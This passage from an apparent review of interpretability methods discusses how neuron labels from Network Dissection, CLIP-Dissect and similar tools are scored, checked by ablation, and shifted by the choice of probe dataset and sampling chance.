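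Rarity also explains some of this. A random set of 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average, so 27 is 90 times what chance would give. Another reason is that Network Dissection scores regions, while an ImageNet class names only one thing in the picture, so a street scene with a bus in it may count as "traffic light". But this does not easily explain the neuron with no buses in its top 100. Its label is probably wrong, or at least wrong for ImageNet pictures. An IoU of 0.11 is compatible with a wrong label, because it guarantees only that at least 11% of the pixels the neuron marks are on buses.

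Gale and colleagues grant that how selective a neuron must be to count as a detector is "a terminological point". One standard they consider reasonable is that the neuron should fire on most images of the object, and most of the images it fires on should show the object. The second requirement is very hard to meet for rare objects. Their evidence against calling these neurons detectors is much stronger than their evidence against the weaker claim that the neurons prefer Monarchs or buses.

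### Which scores penalize bad labels

Oikarinen and colleagues used the lesson of the pets neuron to design two tests for scoring methods. Both start with a neuron, its correct concept, and a list that marks which images show it. The missing-labels test erases each mark with probability one half to imitate a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds marks to random images until the number of marks roughly doubles, to imitate a label that is too general. A good score should fall in both tests.

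Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 100 images marked as showing pets, out of 100,000. Erasing half the marks lowers top-image agreement from 1 to 0.5 and leaves concept coverage at 1. Doubling the marks leaves top-image agreement at 1 and lowers concept coverage to 0.5. The IoU falls to 0.5 in both cases. Plain accuracy, the share of images on which the label and the neuron agree, falls only from 100% to 99.95% when half the marks are erased, because nearly all the images have neither the concept nor the activation. Most of the failures in these tests have this cause. A score that works for common concepts may hardly change when the marks for a rare concept are altered.

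The researchers ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. They counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed a method if this happened more than 90% of the time in every test. These are some of the results for real neurons:

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Verdict |
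|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Weighted PMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
| Top-image agreement | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| Concept coverage | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |

Correlation measures how closely the neuron's activation tracks the presence of the concept. F1 is the harmonic mean of top-image agreement and concept coverage, and AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) combines the same two quantities over a range of thresholds. F1 equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order. Only these five of the 18 scores passed.

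MILAN and CLIP-Dissect choose labels using scores from the weighted PMI family. These scores can fail the extra-labels test if $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty for common concepts, is too small.

Network Dissection's own score therefore passes, but the usual human check on its labels fails. The raters in the 2017 study saw only a neuron's top images, so they judged only whether a label fit those images. The human ratings of CLIP-Dissect's labels have the same flaw. If the raters in either study accepted "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs, the results would not show the error. Oikarinen and Weng created CLIP-Dissect, so this criticism also applies to their own earlier work.

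Passing is necessary for a good score but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, but it changes when the same constant is added to all of a neuron's activations, even though this doesn't affect whether the label is right. The IoU passes too, but Network Dissection's fixed threshold still keeps very common concepts from becoming labels. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with known concepts. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, followed by the IoU with 0.81 and top-image agreement with 0.67. Most of the neurons tested were in the final layer and may differ from hidden ones.

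### Starting from the label

Another way to test a label is to see whether new images of the concept activate the neuron. *CoSy*, the benchmark on which LINE did well, compares the neuron's activations on generated images of the concept with its activations on ordinary photos. A score of 0.5 is chance. In a check on final-layer neurons, the true class names scored 0.98 or 0.99, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

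The benchmark then compared three labeling methods on neurons near the end of six networks. MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65, and CLIP-Dissect between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT, which picks the class name whose images the neuron best separates from the rest, scored between 0.73 and 0.96. Three of CoSy's creators also developed INVERT, and INVERT chooses labels by the same kind of score that the benchmark reports. MILAN's scores are low partly because the image generator can't easily depict labels such as "similar patterns" or "white areas", but labels that vague also give a reader little information.

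Oikarinen and colleagues object that tests of this kind favor labels that are too specific. Pictures of dogs would all activate the pets neuron, so "dog" would score as well as "pet". The ordinary photos don't correct this bias, because CoSy counts them all as lacking the concept, whatever they show. CoSy's main score fell in only 53% of the missing-labels tests on real neurons. LINE's high result therefore doesn't rule out that labels such as "weightlifting" are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated images, which measure concept coverage, with human ratings of the top images, which measure agreement.

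Testing a label on web photos has the same limitation when researchers look only at photos that match the label. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) used Concept Induction to label the 64 neurons of one layer in a network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of scenes. Concept Induction compares images that activate a neuron strongly with images that barely activate it, then searches a hierarchy of concepts drawn from Wikipedia for an expression that fits the first group but not the second. To check a label, the researchers searched Google Images for it and confirmed the label if at least 80% of the results activated the neuron. They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons.

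The neuron with the confirmed label "snowy mountain" fired on 95% of the snowy-mountain pictures, but also on 53% of the pictures retrieved for other labels. The neuron for "fence" fired on all 20 held-out fence pictures and on 79% of the others. A neuron that fired on every picture would pass the 80% criterion for any label.

The strength of the neuron's response supports the mountain label better than these percentages do. Its median activation was 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for other pictures. A statistical test found that 29 of the 32 neurons responded more strongly to their labeled concept. The exceptions were the neurons labeled "cars", "plant" and "field". But six neurons have the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scene categories. The label may be correct for all six without describing how they differ.

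### Scoring labels on all the images

Researchers have kept to top images largely because of cost. Calculating a correlation requires someone to judge whether each image shows the concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Beyond Top Activations*, estimates that this would cost about $600 per label, with three raters for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

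Rating a random sample doesn't work, because it may contain no image of a rare concept. They therefore choose images that are likely to matter. If $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the correlation is the average of their products:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

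Images with a large product affect the result most, so raters should see them more often. Nobody knows $\bar c_i$ in advance, but SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, can roughly estimate it. Answers about images that were more likely to be chosen then get less weight, so the oversampling doesn't bias the result. This method reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 30.

Raters' mistakes are a second problem, since raters were wrong about 13% of the time in a trial. At that rate, if 50 of 50,000 images show a concept, raters would report seeing it in about 6,500 images that don't show it. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was, either a fixed 1% or an estimate from SigLIP. Each label needed two raters for 90 images and cost $0.72.

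An automatic screening with SigLIP first narrowed a larger group of methods to five. Network Dissection and MILAN did poorly and did not reach the human study, partly because Broden lacks words for the animal species that late ImageNet neurons respond to. The five methods labeled 100 random neurons in each of two networks. The table gives average correlations with the fixed 1% estimate. This estimate leaves SigLIP out of the ratings, but SigLIP still helped choose the images.

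| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |

Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but here it could use only one. It chooses the concept that best predicts the neuron's activation over its whole range, while the other methods focus on high activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which rely on language models, did no better overall than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to overly specific labels and uneven quality.

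The researchers helped develop three of the five methods, including the winner, Linear Explanations. That method also uses SigLIP to pick labels by correlation, so it optimizes much the same thing the study measures. Its lead is modest compared with the standard errors, which are between 0.01 and 0.02. The low scores across all five methods are a safer finding than the ranking. Even with SigLIP used in the ratings, the best average correlation was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rating errors lower the figure, and a yes-or-no concept can't predict how strongly a neuron fires. But a one-word label clearly leaves out most of what a typical neuron in these layers does.

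### What the neuron does in the network

A label may perfectly describe what activates a neuron even if the network does not use that neuron. Researchers find out what a neuron contributes by ablating it.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether highly selective neurons matter more than others. Their selectivity index compares a neuron's average activation for its favorite class, $\mu_{max}$, with its average for all other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

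$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A neuron's class selectivity is 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had a correlation of just 0.095 with the damage from ablation. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective neurons tended to do less damage. This was mostly due to the early layers. In an ImageNet network, selective neurons were no more important than the rest. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes and not for features.

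Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that a neuron's class selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. But overall accuracy can hide large effects on single classes. When they ablated a neuron that responds to beds in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Ablating more selective neurons tended to cause larger drops in the worst-affected class. Ablating neurons with a higher IoU for some concept did too, but this relationship was weaker, probably because a concept such as "bed" is useful for several classes.

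Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to groups of neurons. They ablated neurons in the last convolutional layer, which has 512, of a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of scenes. For each class, they ranked the neurons by how much ablating each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling that class from all others, where guessing gives 50%. They used training images for the ranking and separate images to measure the effect of ablating groups.

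| Neurons removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" vs. the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the four neurons most important to the ski resort class reduced accuracy on that class to 64.0%. Network Dissection had labeled these neurons as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across classes, removing a class's 20 most important neurons lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Neurons that were important to many classes also tended to have higher IoU scores.

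Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation can underestimate a neuron's role if other neurons carry the same information. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective neurons. They therefore penalized class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks don't need class selectivity and that it sometimes makes them worse. This doesn't contradict the ski resort result, since a trained network may depend on its snow neuron even if a differently trained one could do without it.

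The ski resort experiment gives the labels some support, because the researchers chose the four neurons by how much their removal reduced accuracy, and the neurons' labels still made sense. But setting a neuron to zero removes everything it contributes, including its responses to things the label doesn't mention, so the drop in accuracy is as consistent with the label "white slopes" as with "snow". MILAN's repair of the network that relied on written class names is a more direct test, because the descriptions determined which neurons to remove.

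## How labels change with the probe dataset

A method can give the same neuron a different label when researchers change the probe dataset, for three possible reasons. The new images may show things that the old ones did not, and a neuron's responses can be measured only on the images in the dataset. The list of concepts may also be different, and the label must come from that list. Finally, the difference may be due to chance, because any set of images is a sample, and a new sample can easily change which of two labels with similar scores ranks higher. Adding more images of the same kind reduces only the effect of chance.

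### One network, two collections of photos

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) ran Network Dissection twice on one ResNet18 trained to recognize the 365 kinds of scenes in Places365. The probe datasets were two parts of Broden, 19,733 photos from ADE20k and 10,103 from Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that passed the 0.04 cut-off with both datasets, 60 had very different labels.

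| Neuron | Label with ADE20k | IoU | Label with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The count depends on which labels one considers very different. The appendix to the full version of the paper marks 69 neurons instead of 60, including two that changed from "car" to "bus", but both counts are about half of the total.

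Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photos and 0.5% of the ADE20k photos. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

A neuron's label can change with the probe dataset because Network Dissection uses that dataset to set the neuron's threshold, the activation level exceeded at only 0.5% of positions. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 10 on horses and about 6 on pool tables. If horses fill 1% of the positions in one collection, the threshold will be about 10, and the neuron's region will contain only horses. In a collection with almost no horses, the threshold may fall to about 6, and the region will contain pool tables. Both labels correctly describe the neuron's strongest responses to the photos in their respective collections.

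Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether their neurons, like this one, responded to several concepts. They checked how each of the 69 neurons scored in one collection for the label it had received with the other. Only seven reached 0.04 for both labels in the same collection. Neuron 239 scored 0.011 for "horse" in ADE20k and 0.0 for "pool table" in Pascal. They concluded that the label changes were not due to neurons responding to several concepts.

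This evidence is weaker than it looks. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04, so neuron 239 could fire on every horse in ADE20k and still score 0.011 if there were few enough horses. Some of the zeros may also come from differences in vocabulary. All nine neurons in the list with the Pascal label "bus" score 0.0 for "bus" in ADE20k, probably because ADE20k calls a bus an "autobus". Neuron 257 may therefore respond to buses in ADE20k too, but its score for "autobus" can be at most 0.042, because a higher score would have changed its label from "tent" to "autobus". That is far below its 0.279 for "bus" in Pascal, but buses may be rarer in ADE20k or look different there. Many of these neurons may well still respond to several concepts.

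### Should the probe images resemble the training images?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the images the network learned from. To measure the resemblance, they retrained only the scene network's final layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. A bird classifier tested the same way, with images from the same source as its training data, reached 89.3%. ADE20k is therefore somewhat closer to Places365 than Pascal is, so by this standard "pool table" is the better label for neuron 239, even though "horse" has a higher IoU.

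Probe images that poorly match the network's task can produce strange labels with high scores. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used ADE20k to probe a network trained to distinguish bird species. The labels for its highest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. On average, people rated the ADE20k labels 1.51 out of 5 for relevance to the bird task, compared with 4.30 for labels based on bird photos and a list of bird-related concepts.

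Both of these studies changed the concepts along with the images. CLIP-Dissect's word list is separate from the images, so the images can be changed alone. Oikarinen and Weng did this for the output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose correct labels are the class names. The table shows how similar the labels were to the class names, measured with mpnet, when the method chose from 20,000 common words. It also shows how often the method chose the correct name from the 1,000 class names.

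| Probe images | Similarity to class name | Exact name found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.37 | 46.2% |
| Broden | 0.39 | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation set | 0.53 | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation set and Broden | 0.52 | 95.4% |

The CIFAR-100 images came from its training set, which has 50,000 images, as many as ImageNet's validation set. The gap in results is therefore due to the images themselves, which in CIFAR-100 are tiny and cover only 100 classes. Adding Broden to ImageNet made almost no difference, probably because CLIP-Dissect uses only a neuron's top 100 images and few of them came from Broden.

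CLIP-Dissect can sometimes identify a concept that none of the probe images show. CIFAR-100 has no classes for dogs or birds, but when the method used its images, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It correctly labeled the neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron using pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This probably works because the pictures that activate a heron neuron most are also the ones CLIP scores as most similar to a heron. Network Dissection can't do this, since the IoU is always 0 for a concept that isn't in the images. A person who checked the heron labels against the neurons' top images would probably reject them, although they are correct.

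The advice to match the training data is hard to follow with methods that need annotated images, because few annotated collections exist. Ramaswamy and colleagues also warn that annotating the training images may lead to overfitting, so the explanations might not hold for new images. Even a perfectly matched probe dataset could miss some of what a neuron responds to. If neuron 239 does respond to horses, someone who probed it only with scene photos might never find out, even though a horse in front of a house could affect the network's answer. Probing with training images also can't distinguish concepts that always occur together. If every snowy picture shows a mountain, "snow" and "mountain" will fit a neuron about equally well.

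Language models have the same problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activate neurons in BERT, an early language model. A neuron's top sentences often have an obvious theme in one collection of texts and a different theme in another. A neuron can therefore seem to stand for one simple concept when it responds to something far more complex. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for weighted sums of neurons. They attribute it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to each collection containing only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

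Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Position* (2026) cites their result and recommends testing explanations on data unlike the data that produced them. This is compatible with the advice of Ramaswamy and colleagues, because researchers can use images like the training data to find a label, then use other images to learn where it stops being accurate. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) found in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* that even small changes to the probe images can alter the labels.

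### The concepts on offer

La Rosa and Gilpin also labeled a scene network twice with the same ADE20k photos and the same list of words, first using regions that people had marked for each concept and then using regions marked by a segmentation model that accepts any word. The labels were logical formulas, one for each of five ranges of a neuron's activation. The two versions shared 86% of their concepts for the lowest range but only 56% for the highest. The high agreement for the lowest range means little, because the method often defaults to the same uninformative formula there.

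Some of the disagreements at the top are minor. One neuron was labeled "CD player" with the human annotations and "video player" with the model's. Others are plain errors, such as tanks the model marked as arcade machines. In other cases, the list had no word for the pattern the neuron responded to, so the neuron received a different substitute label in each version.

Adding the missing concept can fix this, but someone has to think of it first. One neuron was labeled "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, but judging by its images, it seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, which were not on the concept list. When La Rosa and Gilpin added these concepts, the method included them in the label and the IoU rose. Adding an unsuitable concept does little harm, because the method will select one that fits better.

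### Chance in the sample

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) study how much a label depends on chance. They treat labeling as machine learning in reverse. Training means finding a network that matches a given human concept, while labeling means finding a concept that matches a given neuron. Both use a sample of images to estimate how good the match would be on all the images the sample was drawn from, so the theory that limits the gap between a network's score on its training data and its true score also applies to labels.

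Let $|C|$ be the number of candidate concepts and $n$ the number of images that count toward the score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured score of every concept is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many images. The number of concepts matters much less, because it appears inside a logarithm.

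Accuracy uses every image. With 1,000 concepts, 95% confidence and 10,000 images, the bound is about 0.023. IoU uses only the images that contain the concept or activate the neuron. With 550 such images, the bound is about 0.098, and increasing the number of concepts to 20,000 would raise it only to 0.111.

The chosen label can be worse than the best one by up to twice the bound $r$, because its score may be too high by $r$ and the best label's score too low by $r$. In this example, the gap can be up to 0.046 for accuracy and 0.196 for the IoU. Accuracy has the smaller bound, but it is a poor score for rare concepts.

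An error of 0.098 is more than twice Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, so a label with a measured IoU of 0.10 could have a true IoU close to zero. Reducing the bound to 0.04 would take about 3,300 relevant images, or about 60,000 images in all at the same rate. This is a worst-case bound, and typical errors are smaller. It also doesn't apply directly to Network Dissection, which counts pixels instead of images. Pixels from the same lamp are not independent, and a thousand of them provide much less information than a thousand lamps, so treating each pixel as a separate observation would make the bound far too small.

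Yan and colleagues also propose a practical check based on the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. It works as follows:

1. Draw images at random from the probe dataset, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. Do this 100 times.
2. Label the neuron separately with each of the 100 sets.
3. Starting with the most frequent label, collect labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

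If 70 of 100 runs return "dog", 20 return "cat", 6 return "fur" and 4 return something else, the result is the set "dog", "cat" and "fur". In one test with CLIP-Dissect, the 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the network has to process each image only once.

On the ResNet-50 neurons that Yan and colleagues show, Network Dissection's labels were steadier than CLIP-Dissect's. They suggest that this is because Network Dissection uses the location of the activation within the image. The averages for three networks show that it is not always steadier:

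| Network | Network Dissection: share of runs with the most frequent label | CLIP-Dissect: share of runs with the most frequent label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |

Steadiness is not the same as correctness, since a method that labeled every neuron "dog" would be perfectly steady.

Under certain assumptions, Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. The bound depends on how likely a single run is to pick the wrong label, which depends on the number of images and on how clearly the right label beats the others. A set that covers 95 of the 100 runs therefore doesn't necessarily contain the right label 95% of the time. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent, although they all draw from the same images.

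The project page presents the bootstrap as a test of whether a different probe dataset would give the same concept, but it can test this only for a dataset of the same kind. About 12% of Pascal's 10,103 photos contain dogs, so in nearly every set drawn from them the share will be between 11% and 13%, and in none will it be close to ADE20k's 0.5%. Neuron 239 could therefore get the label "horse" in all 100 runs with Pascal and "pool table" in all 100 with ADE20k.

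The guarantee also assumes that the list includes the right concept. If a neuron responds to shop windows but the list has no word for them, every run will return a substitute. If all 100 runs return "trade name", the label will look perfectly reliable.
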